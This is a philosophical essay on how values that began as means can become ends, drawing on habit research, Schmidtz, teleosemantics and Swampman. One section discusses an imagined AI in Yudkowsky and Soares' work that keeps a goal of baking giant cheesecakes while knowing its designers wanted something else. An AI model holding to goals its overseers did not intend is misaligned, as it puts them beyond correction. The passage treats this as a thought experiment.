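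Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who played a game on their phones for longer became less sensitive to the loss of its rewards. But the most engaged players, who got the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to stop responding once the reward had lost its value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that made people's responses inflexible within about an hour. Its first version excluded around half of the participants and the next about 30%, and nobody has yet checked whether it measures the habits people have in daily life. Repetition can evidently make people inflexible, but people can also repeat an action many times and still keep its purpose in mind. The daughter's thousands of honest transactions therefore don't settle whether her honesty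 is a habit.

### Why persistence is not enough

The experiment doesn't support the claim that the overtrained rat has come to value pressing the lever. The rat presses when it sees the lever, but nothing suggests that it would learn a new trick to reach the lever, or give up food it likes for the chance to press. An agent that wants something for its own sake looks for other ways to get it when the usual way fails. Allport's banker misses the sea even though he can't see it from his office, and he would presumably buy a boat to get back to it.

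Behavior that persists after its reward is gone also has more than one possible explanation. A man who has lost his taste for fish but still goes fishing may be acting from habit, or he may enjoy the river. His loss of taste shows only that he doesn't go for the fish. Allport's evidence has the same weakness, since his list of motives that outlast their causes includes tics and phobias as well as Louis Pasteur's devotion to research. All of these persist, but people with phobias would generally be glad to lose their fears.

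People often treat their own habits as errors. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* reports an experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues in which people tried not to respond for outcomes that had lost their value. A plan of the form "if I see this picture, I will do that" reduced slips more than a resolution not to press for a particular outcome. Someone who makes such a plan already knows what she wants and is trying to stop a habit from interfering with it, so it would be odd to call the habit one of her ends.

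### When a reward weakens an interest

Conversely, people can begin to treat an activity they enjoyed for its own sake as a means. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens back in the classroom and offered no prizes. The children who had drawn for a promised prize spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise.

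Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. They explain that a child who has drawn for a prize comes to see drawing as something one does for prizes. The surprise group supports this explanation, because those children received the same certificate but could not have drawn in order to get it.

Psychologists then disagreed for years about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not reduce interest overall. They found a reduction only when rewards were tangible, expected and given merely for doing the task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that more kinds of reward reduce interest, including rewards for finishing a task or doing it well, though praise tended to increase it. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 that the result depends on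 how interesting the task was initially, and that rewards can raise people's interest in dull tasks. Part of the dispute is therefore about which experiments should be averaged together. Both sides accept that paying people simply for doing what they already enjoy can make them do less of it afterwards.

This is consistent with Allport's factory workers keeping up the faster pace after the bonus stopped, because their speed shows what they were used to. The nursery experiment measured what children chose to do when they were free to do something else, which is a better guide to what someone values as an end.

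If these results carry over to moral training, the shopkeepers might have taught their daughter that honesty is for earning coins if they had given her one for every honest day. Praise would have been less likely to teach her that. This extrapolates from studies of drawing and puzzles, which usually lasted a few weeks, to a trait that parents teach over many years.

### Choosing an end for a reason

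People can also acquire a new end deliberately, for an ordinary practical reason. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) describes Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life and wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and later she practises surgery for its own sake.

Kate's early goal was to acquire goals. Schmidtz calls such a goal a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve it by giving birth to other ends. It gave her a reason to *choose* surgery, but it is not her reason to *pursue* surgery, since by then she already has a career. She values operating well on her patients, and her teenage worry about the future is not part of that.

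Schmidtz rejects the objection that if Kate took up surgery in order to have a career, she must still be doing it for that reason. He argues that nothing in the definitions requires this, so it would have to be a fact of human psychology, and it looks false. He may have cultivated his love of writing partly to help him get a university job. If the objection were right, he could not still want to write after he retires.

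Schmidtz allows that some people keep their original reason. Suppose Kate became a surgeon for the prestige and still practises for that reason. If she stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon. So a career can be either an instrumental or a terminal value, and taking away the original reason can show which.

### Whether the value should lapse when the reason does

When Kate becomes a surgeon, she achieves her teenage goal, and achieving a goal gives no cause for regret or revision. The shopkeepers' reason is less secure, because they wanted customers every week and honesty had to keep bringing them in.

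In a similar example from Schmidtz, someone might be healthier if she ate broccoli for the taste than if she ate it for her health. This gives her a reason to cultivate the taste, but only while she cares about health and broccoli is good for her. If she finds out that broccoli makes her ill, she has a reason to try to lose the taste. But she still likes broccoli, so she would lose a pleasure by giving it up, while someone who had eaten it only for her health would not.

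Suppose that customers can tell a trader who is really honest from one who is honest only when watched, and that their trust is worth £100 a week. Undetected cheating would bring in £30 a week. A trader who cared only about money and could choose her own character would choose real honesty and be £70 a week better off. Then her shop closes, so she loses the £100, and her remaining chances to cheat are worth £5 a week. Someone in her position who didn't already value honesty would have no financial reason to start.

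The daughter has lost a reason for having acquired the value of honesty, but that doesn't give her a reason to get rid of it. To her, £5 from cheating is not worth having. She would have a reason to give up honesty if it led to a loss she minded more, as the broccoli does. For example, she might be unable to keep a job because she corrects her manager in front of clients.

A value that disappeared as soon as it stopped being useful might also fail to do what people acquired it for. If customers knew that the trader would start cheating once honesty became unprofitable, they would have less reason to trust her beforehand. Schmidtz makes a related point about love. Kate marries partly to have someone to live for, and her husband dies in a car accident. If her devotion to him had been only a means to that end, it should now end, and she should calmly look for a replacement, but she can't. Schmidtz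 suggests that she let the attachment grow so deep because a deep attachment gave her more to live for, and that it could do so only by no longer depending on that benefit.

Unlike Kate, who chose her career and her husband, the daughter learned honesty before she could choose. Schmidtz extends his account to ends that simply grip people, which he says are in some sense rational if acquiring them served an end the person had at the time. The trade was her parents' concern, so he could say at most that honesty won the child their approval or gave her something to care about.

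### The mistake in a lost purpose

Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* describes people who continue an activity after it has stopped serving its end, which he regards as a serious failure. In one example, a Soviet shoe factory beats its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes. In another, a student plans to forget a course on twelfth-century knitting patterns after the exam, but works hard at it because the university requires it for a degree and an employer requires the degree.

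Yudkowsky thinks people seldom make this mistake with their own plans, such as driving to the supermarket for chocolate, but that it arises when many people share the work. Someone paid each time a car door opens has no reason to care whether the driver reaches the shop, and each further step loses more information and incentive. Yudkowsky adds that, by the standards of decision theory, it makes no sense for instrumental value to become independent of the end it serves.

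This need not contradict what Schmidtz says about Kate, because nobody in Yudkowsky's examples has come to love the intermediate step. The factory managers don't treasure tiny shoes, the student is bored by knitting patterns, and the man at the car door wants his fee. In each case somebody still wants the original result and isn't getting it, such as the people with cold feet who need shoes that fit. Kate's surgery leaves no such want unmet.

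People still disagree about whether letting a means become an end is itself a mistake. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's model exactly would keep its means and ends apart. But the model only describes how to serve the ends an agent has, so it doesn't show that a person who has acquired a new end is wrong to pursue it. A miser has forgotten what money is for, if we judge him only by his earlier aims. If he still wants to be warm and well but won't pay for coal or a doctor, he is also failing by the standards he has now. The daughter need not be in that position, since she may have to give up very little that she wants in order to be honest.

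One of Yudkowsky's warnings does apply to her, because she learned her rule from other people. He says a swordsman trained by a teacher may not understand why he parries at one moment and springs at another, and so may miss the exceptions. The daughter may likewise apply the shop's rules where they have no point. She might refuse to keep a surprise party secret because her parents told her never to mislead anyone. To find such errors, she has to ask what each rule was for. She should also be slow to decide that a practice has lost its purpose, because it may have more than one. A school that teaches little may still sort pupils for employers, and her honesty lets her friends rely on her whether or not there is a shop.

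### Relief or loss

A workable test is to tell the person that the means no longer works and that she may stop without penalty, and see whether she is relieved or still has something to lose. The knitting student would close his book at once if the university posted him his degree. Kate would lose what she cares about if she accepted a surgeon's salary and standing on condition that she never operate again. The mother in Allport's example is free to leave her son but doesn't want to.

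Habit tends to produce a weaker reaction than either. In the shock experiment, a student whose foot moves after the electrodes have come off her wrist notices the slip and corrects it, without being delighted or sorry to stop.

Some people have something to lose by stopping, even though they don't value what they do. Allport quotes a man in confinement who craved alcohol every three weeks and had cramps and nausea if he could not drink. So it also helps to ask whether the person would be glad to lose the urge itself, if that could happen painlessly. Many drinkers would, but Kate would probably refuse a pill that left her bored by surgery.

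First reactions can also mislead. A man who has just retired may feel lost for a month because his mornings are empty, then find that he doesn't miss the work. Another may enjoy the rest at first and begin to miss the work months later. What people do later is better evidence than what they say at first, especially if they go to some trouble to find a new outlet for the old interest.

The test identifies an end but doesn't show that the end is good. The miser would certainly feel the loss of his hoard. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to care about anything else. He would lose nearly everything if he gave up chess, which is part of what is wrong with his situation.

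The daughter can ask this question about each of her habits separately. Her parents taught her to count out change aloud in front of the customer, so that nobody could suspect a trick. If her new employer stops taking cash, she may keep murmuring numbers for a week and then be pleased to have one less thing to do. If the employer tells her that overcharging tourists is safe because they never come back, she learns that honesty no longer protects the trade. But overcharging them would still be cheating, and if she minds that for its own sake, honesty has become an end for her.

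## Separating what produced a value from what it aims at

We can fairly easily tell what produced the daughter's honesty from what it aims at, since her parents wanted customers and she wants not to cheat. This is harder with values that natural selection produced. People often say that a mother's love is really about spreading her genes, or that a sweet tooth is really about calories, as though the cause of a value were what it aims at.

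The claim to test is that what produced a value does not determine what it aims at. If so, someone could know exactly how a liking arose and still have to find out separately what would satisfy it.

### Why a warbler flies south

In a 1961 article, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a cold air mass arrived that night. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so the ancestors that left in time had more offspring. Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second kind ultimate. "Ultimate" here refers only to the evolutionary cause, not to a final goal of the bird, which may know nothing about winter.

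Two years later, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the subject further, into four questions. Biologists can ask what mechanism triggers a behaviour, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved from the behaviour of ancestors. A good answer to one doesn't rule out a good answer to another. A father gets up at three in the morning because his baby is crying and he is worried about her. Ancestors who got up also left more descendants, but this doesn't mean his worry conceals a calculation. His worry is part of the mechanism that gets him up, and natural selection helps explain why he has a mechanism of that kind.

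### Carrying out adaptations

Biologists often describe what selection favours as inclusive genetic fitness. This counts the offspring an organism produces by its own efforts and the extra offspring its help enables relatives to have, each weighted by how closely it is related to the organism. A woman's child has a weight of 1/2 and her niece 1/4. If she gives up having one child and this enables her sister to have three more, she loses 1/2 and gains 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so her inclusive fitness rises. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that relatedness depends on genetic variation within a species, not the total number of shared genes, since people share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees.

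Yudkowsky imagines agents that want only to pass on their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce, and a grandmother among them would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden on the family and then kill herself.

In a 1992 chapter, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out adaptations, the inherited mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not pursue fitness itself. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* illustrates this with taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but people still have the same taste buds, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. People choosing chocolates also don't consider what would have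 suited a hunter-gatherer.

Yudkowsky's other example is a Phillips screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn cross-headed screws, but its shape doesn't change to fit a slotted one. The purpose was in the designer's mind. A murderer may use the screwdriver as a weapon, and a child may later use it as a chisel. Yudkowsky therefore separates the tool's cause, its shape, its consequences and its meaning to various users, and notes that only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. The comparison helps with purposes but not with content, because a screwdriver doesn't want anything. A liking is *for* something, and what makes it a liking for that thing still needs to be explained.

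The philosopher David Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, argues that selection gave people many separate desires, rather than a single desire for reproductive success, because our ancestors could seldom have worked out the best way to reproduce. They could work out how to get food, warmth and sex, which went together with reproductive success reasonably well. Yudkowsky adds that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. An animal learns best from a reward that comes soon after what it did, so an apple has to taste good in autumn, although its benefit comes when the animal survives the winter and breeds. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked, because selection works by small changes and could not start again with a cleaner design.

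People's choices suggest that they aren't pursuing fitness, even badly. A chess program that loses because it can't look far enough ahead still selects moves to win, and better information changes its move. If someone eating ice cream were likewise doing her best for her genes with outdated information, better information should change what she does. But couples who know that contraception prevents pregnancy go on using it, usually for that reason. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, and few men do.

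### Small families and later descendants

Contraception is good evidence that people don't want as many children as possible, but weaker evidence that they don't want as many *descendants* as possible, because a parent with fewer children can do more for each. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that bred as fast as it could would not succeed in the real world. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and reported evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced. A small modern family could therefore be a good long-term strategy for spreading genes, if two well-educated children founded a more prosperous line than six poor ones.

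In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this idea with records of births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They followed 13,672 of the babies through official registers and linked them to all their registered descendants born by the end of 2009. The babies' parents had 3.2 children on average, and the babies themselves went on to have 1.7.

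Small families did help the children succeed. Those from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, even after the researchers adjusted for the parents' social position and other differences at birth. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of this advantage remained two generations later, though it was weaker.

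The advantage did not lead to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from larger families were no less likely to survive, marry or have children. Among the people born in the hospital, those with more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the relationship was nearly a straight line even for the largest families. If a moderate number of children had been best for long-term fitness, the line should have levelled off or turned down.

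Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. They used Swedish birth and death rates from 2009 to predict how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and summed the results. A young grandchild expected to have 1.8 children would add 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45 to the total, while a child past childbearing age would add nothing. The total correlated at 0.84 with the number of children a person had, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. So people who stopped at two generally gave up long-term fitness by doing so.

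The cohort comes from one part of one country with an unusually strong welfare state, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data. Studies elsewhere had similar findings about wealth and births. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* examined Chilean women who had finished having children. They had an average of 2.7 children each, and women of higher social position had fewer. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, suggests that the biggest challenge for a model of human fertility is to explain why births fell so far while living standards rose so much. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, researchers who apply evolutionary theory to human behaviour long assumed that people in industrial societies don't maximise fitness, which may be one reason they studied those societies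 so little.

But we can't infer motives from birth records. A couple might want a long line of descendants and wrongly believe that a small family is the way to get one. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation fits the evidence better. He argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to weigh them against having children, because wealth and status used to predict which children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, nearly all children survive, while people can spend almost any amount of money and time pursuing status. People still want wealth and status as their ancestors did, but getting them no longer leads to more descendants.

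### Whether evolution missed its target

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes evolution as having a single goal that "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". Yudkowsky knows that evolution has no mind and calls it a blind idiot god, but the image of splintering still suggests that evolution aimed at something and missed.

On another view, fitness was never a target. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four major definitions of fitness and argues that under each of them, fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. In a cold valley, animals with thick coats leave more offspring. If the valley warms up, animals with thin coats do. A biologist can say that the fitter animals spread in both periods, but fitness is not an additional cause alongside the cold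 winters and the hot summers. Similarly, people have a sweet tooth because selection favoured one where sugar was scarce, so on this view it was not a failed attempt to create a desire for fitness.

Coats became thick and then thin because each change helped the animals to reproduce. Reproduction is what the two changes have in common, which makes fitness useful in explaining evolution. Defenders of the target could point to this, but a common explanation doesn't establish a target. The bends in a river all form as water flows downhill, yet a river stopped by a dam hasn't failed to reach a goal.

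The dispute over whether evolution had a target makes less difference to the content of values than it may seem to. If evolution had a target, people mostly desire other things, and if it had none, their desires had no target to inherit. The dispute does affect whether it makes sense to say that desires have misfired. Evolution is not a person, so a woman who worries that she is letting it down by using contraception is mistaken, but she could still ask whether people should side with selection, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued.

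### How history might fix what a desire is about

Some philosophers of mind nevertheless hold that selection does determine what desires are about. Their theories are called teleosemantic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), these theories hold that the content of a mental state depends at least partly on functions, which most explain by a history of selection. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Papineau developed the best-known versions.

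Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, each prompting a particular kind of behaviour. According to teleosemantics, the leopard call is about leopards because its function is to prompt behaviour that suits the presence of a leopard. If a monkey gives the call when there is no leopard, the call is false.

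The same method threatens to give a strange result when it is applied to a liking for sweetness:

1. The liking leads someone to bite into things. She may get a ripe pear, or she may get a wax one from a bowl of ornaments. Only the pear satisfies the liking, so its content can't be simply whatever it leads to.
2. To pick out the right result, the theory asks which effect led selection to favour the liking.
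3. Ancestors with the liking ate more ripe fruit, so eating sweet things is one such effect.
4. But selection favoured eating ripe fruit only because the fruit supplied energy, the energy helped people to survive and have children, and the children carried copies of their genes. Each of these effects also helped the liking to spread.
5. The liking therefore seems to be for copies of genes at least as much as for sweetness. The desires for warmth and sex end in the same place, so every desire would have the same final object.

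If this were right, a value's origin would determine its content, and people who say that a sweet tooth is really about something else would be literally correct. A childless woman who had enjoyed sweet food all her life would never have got what she wanted from it.

Papineau calls this string of effects a "concertina" of functions. To choose among them, he borrows a test from the philosopher Karen Neander, who asks what would count as a *malfunction*. Lungs help get oxygen to the muscles. If the muscles run short because the heart is weak, the lungs may still be working properly, but if blood leaves the lungs without oxygen, they are malfunctioning. The function specific to the lungs is therefore to put oxygen into the blood, and the later effects also depend on other organs.

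By this test, the peculiar function of a liking for sweetness is to get people to eat sweet things, not to produce later effects such as absorbing sugar or having children. If the liking never gets someone to eat anything sweet, the liking itself may be faulty. If she eats plenty of fruit but her gut can't absorb the sugar, her gut is faulty. If she absorbs the sugar but has no children, the explanation may lie in her ovaries or in her plans for her life. Papineau makes the same argument about the desire for sex, whose peculiar function is sexual activity, not conception.

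The test needs refining, because a person who craves a pear and finds the bowl empty has a desire that is unsatisfied but working properly. Papineau could say that the liking's own function is to get her to eat sweet things when some are available and she is right about where they are.

What a desire is for also depends on which system the desire belongs to. Papineau concedes in a footnote that if we treated beliefs and desires as part of a larger system for conceiving children, a man's beliefs about possible sexual partners would be about possible co-conceivers. To avoid this, he says, we have to insist that only the system of beliefs and desires counts. There is some reason to do so, because that is the system in which a person chooses between a pear and a biscuit, and her choices vary with what she thinks will taste sweet. They don't vary in the same way with what she thinks will spread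 her genes. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial whether this kind of reply fully settles what a desire is for.

### Frogs, bacteria and the kimu

Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses a signal. A frog's eye sends a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. To find out what the signal means, Millikan looks at the past occasions when this response helped frogs survive, and asks how the signal had to match the world for the response to work in its usual way. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the signal means that frog food is present. Offspring came later and did not have to be there when the signal occurred. Her method therefore keeps gene copies out of the signal's meaning, though for a different reason from Papineau's.

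Calories may be part of what a desire for sweetness aims at. If a sweet taste is a signal to the mechanisms that control eating, then eating in response to it usually worked because the food was nourishing. On this reading, the taste would mean something like "nourishing food", and it would be false when saccharin caused it.

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to make this kind of objection. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu want to see red. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill represents an absence of snorf, though a living kimu may never have seen a snorf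 and might not recognise one. Pietroski adds that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag in it.

Millikan accepts the result. She argues that what a state represents can differ from the visible features that trigger it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent its food as nourishing. Carolyn Price defends her on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But someone who enjoys seeing red could climb for that reason alone, just as people climb hills for the view. Sweetness also seems to favour Pietroski. People who want something sweet will happily take a drink they know has no calories, and it would be odd to tell them they had made a mistake. Neander's theory also supports Pietroski's view of the kimu. She holds that a visual system represents what it has the function of responding to, and selection can't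 have favoured a sensitivity to snorf that the kimu never had.

Dretske met a similar problem with bacteria. Some contain tiny magnets that steer them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they may swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a creature's representations have definite content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A child who finds sweets by the wrapper, then by the smell, and later by the rattle of a tin is tracking the sweets rather than any one clue. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, perhaps because it would rule out representations that animals are born with.

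### Values that selection never saw

None of these theories limits history to natural selection. Papineau notes that a desire for ice cream can get its function from learning, although no remote ancestor ever tasted any. The theories can therefore also cover the daughter's honesty and the concertina. Her honest dealing won her parents' praise and brought in customers. Neander's test gives the same kind of answer here as it did for sweetness. The function peculiar to the daughter's value is to make her deal honestly, because praise also depended on her parents being present, and trade also depended on enough people in the town needing groceries.

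Some desires have no suitable history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Nobody has ever gained anything from such a desire. Other people want to change the past, which no desire could bring about. Papineau could reply that history gives content to some basic beliefs and desires, and so to the concepts in them, which people then combine in new ways. He would still have to work out the details, but if the reply succeeds, only so much can be inferred about a new desire from the history of its concepts, just as only so much can be inferred about a new sentence from the history of its words. For example, someone who wants Lincoln's pen to survive uses concepts with long histories, but none of those histories involved preserving the pen.

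### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson described a case that tests whether desires need a history. A chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman, who behaves just as Davidson would. Standard teleosemantics implies that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, because nothing in him has the right past. Davidson's own theory, which used history but not functions, implies the same.

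Suppose a duplicate of the daughter forms in the same way behind the shop counter just as a customer overpays. The duplicate hands back the extra money. Does she want to be honest?

It is natural to say yes, since she would hand the money back even if nobody could ever find out, and she would be upset if someone made her keep it. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau recalls that he used to deny that Swampman had beliefs and desires, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would then be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think it acceptable to painlessly kill conscious animals that can't make plans or form relationships, and beings without beliefs and desires could do neither.

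David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raise a similar problem about medicine. They imagine a patient who can no longer form certain beliefs and receives a brain implant that formed by accident overnight in the laboratory. If the implant worked perfectly, it would be absurd for her to complain that it had no history of selection.

Millikan and Neander give the opposite answer. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye comes about without selection or design, so people who imagine Swampman's eyes assume out of habit that they are for seeing. Neander thinks the same habit leads people to assume that Swampman has thoughts. Both philosophers compare the case to water. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H2O, but if water is H2O, no such water could ever have existed. Likewise, on their view, Swampman might exist but couldn't have desires, even if people can imagine him having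 them.

Papineau now rejects both sides' assumption that the case bears on his theory. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about which states play the roles of belief and desire in the actual world. A thirsty traveller in an alien desert would gladly drink a liquid that was just like water but chemically different, and this is no objection to chemistry. Similarly, something without a history might play the role of desire in a merely possible world, and there we would care about the role. Peter Schulte objects that teleosemantics was meant to explain what desires are, and that if a being could have desires without any history of selection, they can't be defined by such a history.

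Some philosophers take positions in between. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states come to have content if the structures behind them persist for the right kind of causal reason. Perhaps the duplicate would go on being honest partly because customers thanked her for it, and would acquire a history of her own within weeks. Bence Nanay drops the requirement of a past and makes a trait's function depend on what *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. On this account, Swampman's heart has a function from the start, though other philosophers have heavily criticised the account.

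The intuition that the duplicate wants to be honest is hard to give up, and answering "no" means overriding it for the sake of a theory that is still in dispute. If she does want to be honest, the value has the same content whether it comes from careful parents or a freak accident. If she doesn't, a value needs a history to have any content. But even then, the original daughter, who has a history, wants not to cheat, and this doesn't mean she wants customers or copies of her genes.

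### What survives of the claim

A history of selection or learning may be part of what makes a desire about one thing and not another, so the claim that origin does not determine content was too strong. But history may help to fix a value's content without the value's ultimate function being that content. Papineau needs this weaker claim as much as his critics do, because without it he could not distinguish a desire for sex from a desire for children. Millikan comes closest to resisting it, but even her theory puts the content of a taste no further along the chain of effects than food.

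Evolutionary biology alone can't establish that a mother really wants copies of her genes. Supporting that claim would require evidence about what would satisfy her, and mothers' love for adopted children is evidence against it.

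## Whether an agent can know the origin of a value and be unmoved

A mother may learn that natural selection favoured her love because it helped to spread copies of genes, and still want her child to do well. She may also wonder whether she ought to feel differently now. The shopkeepers' daughter can wonder the same thing about her honesty. Yudkowsky thinks that neither of them has to feel differently, because they have only their own values to judge by.

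### Judging values by the values one has

In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, one speaker tries to show that love and beauty matter apart from anything evolution made people care about. This speaker suggests that altruism is important because it takes us outside ourselves and gives life a higher meaning. The other speaker replies that this argument only appeals to slightly different values. It would not persuade "a ghost of perfect emptiness", an imagined mind that cares about nothing.

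The same reply applies to facts about a value's history. The news gives the mother a reason to judge her love by how well it spreads her genes only if she already wants to spread them. She has to use her present values to decide what to make of the news, and those include love for her child.

Having a cause is not enough to discredit a value, though some people feel that a value loses something once they know what caused it. If it were enough, it would discredit every value, including whichever one led somebody to object. Yudkowsky's example is the beauty of flowers. Flowers evolved to attract bees, and healthy flowers are a sign of fertile land, so unsurprisingly people evolved to like them. He says that this explains the beauty of flowers without explaining it away, and that a value with no such history would be the product of random noise, "which is hardly any better." A critic therefore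 has to say what is wrong with a particular origin, for instance that it leaves a moral belief without evidence.

Love is still open to criticism. In a comment on an earlier version of the essay, one reader asked whether people's admiration for love might be a bias, since love breaks hearts and people use it to make claims on one another. Another reader answered that valuing love is neither rational nor irrational. But the first reader's complaint could still change how someone loves, because most people who love also want to avoid hurting anyone. Learning that love evolved doesn't, by itself, show them that love is keeping them from anything else they want.

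### The giant cheesecakes

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page of the companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to an imagined artificial intelligence that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects on this goal, it notices that having it leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. They call such a goal self-endorsing. The machine may fully understand that its designers wanted something else, but that doesn't make the goal less effective at producing cheesecakes.

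If the machine keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments, it will probably want to correct its overconfidence, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But it could correct every mistake in its beliefs about the world and never find anything wrong with wanting cheesecakes.

A human observer might ask why such a clever machine doesn't get bored with its values or reason its way out of them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the machine asking in return why people are "trapped" in loving their families, or why they can't break free of loving the memory of the day a daughter was born. Most parents would find that question strange, even if they knew a lot about where parental love comes from.

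The comparison supports a claim about consistency, but it doesn't show that a parent's love and the desire for cheesecakes are equally good. A philosopher who thinks children matter in themselves can say the parent is responding to something the machine has missed.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) discusses an imaginary case of Derek Parfit's that makes the gap between consistency and rationality clearer. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. If Parfit is right, an agent can be consistent, know exactly how it got a preference, and still be irrational to have it. But the objection to the man's preference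 is that agony hurts as much on a Tuesday as on any other day, which is true however he came to have the preference.

An agent with a single goal can't fail the test of self-endorsement, but most people have several goals, and these can conflict. A man may crave drink but want to be rid of the craving so that he can be a reliable father. People settle such conflicts with other values they already have, so more reflection doesn't necessarily make them better people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the companion, notes that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous. The man whose father taught him to despise the neighbours over a fence may drop his contempt if he also wants to be fair to people, but otherwise thinking harder may only help him find ways to annoy them.

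### Three ways that history can change a choice

The expected-utility model can state the argument exactly. Let *h* be a fact about the agent's history, such as why the daughter's parents taught her honesty. Once she knows *h*, the expected utility of an action *a* is:

EU(a, given h) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a, h) × U(o, h)

Here P(o | a, h) is the chance of an outcome given the action and the history, and U(o, h) is how much she wants that outcome given the history. Suppose she learns nothing from *h* about what will happen, so P(o | a, h) = P(o | a). Suppose also that she doesn't care about *h*, so U(o, h) = U(o). Then *h* drops out of the sum. Every action has the same expected utility as before she learned *h*, so she makes the same choice.

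Learning *h* can therefore change her choice only if it changes her forecast, if she cares about the history itself, or if she is unsure of her utility function and takes her history as evidence about it.

A changed forecast can change what the daughter does when the customer overpays. If her honesty has a weight of 10 on the earlier scale, keeping the extra money is worth −5 to her when the chance of discovery is 25%, and 4 when it is 10%. She has always believed the chance is 25%, so she returns the money. Then she learns that her parents exaggerated the risk to frighten her and that the chance is really 10%, so she keeps it. She wants to be honest as much as she did before, and she would have made the same choice if she had read the 10% figure in a trade magazine.

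The daughter might also care about the history itself. She already knows that the risk is 10%, and now she learns that the family rule against cheating began with her grandmother, whom she adored. She wants to stay loyal to her grandmother, so breaking the rule is worth −6 to her on the same scale. Keeping the money is then worth 4 − 6 = −2, and she returns it. Someone who had hated the grandmother might enjoy breaking her rule, so the same fact could make that person more inclined to keep the money.

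Even when one of these conditions holds, the choice may stay the same. If the daughter is sad to learn that her parents were thinking of the till, and the sadness lowers the value of both options by 8, she acts as before. A person can thus be upset about where a value came from without a reason to act differently.

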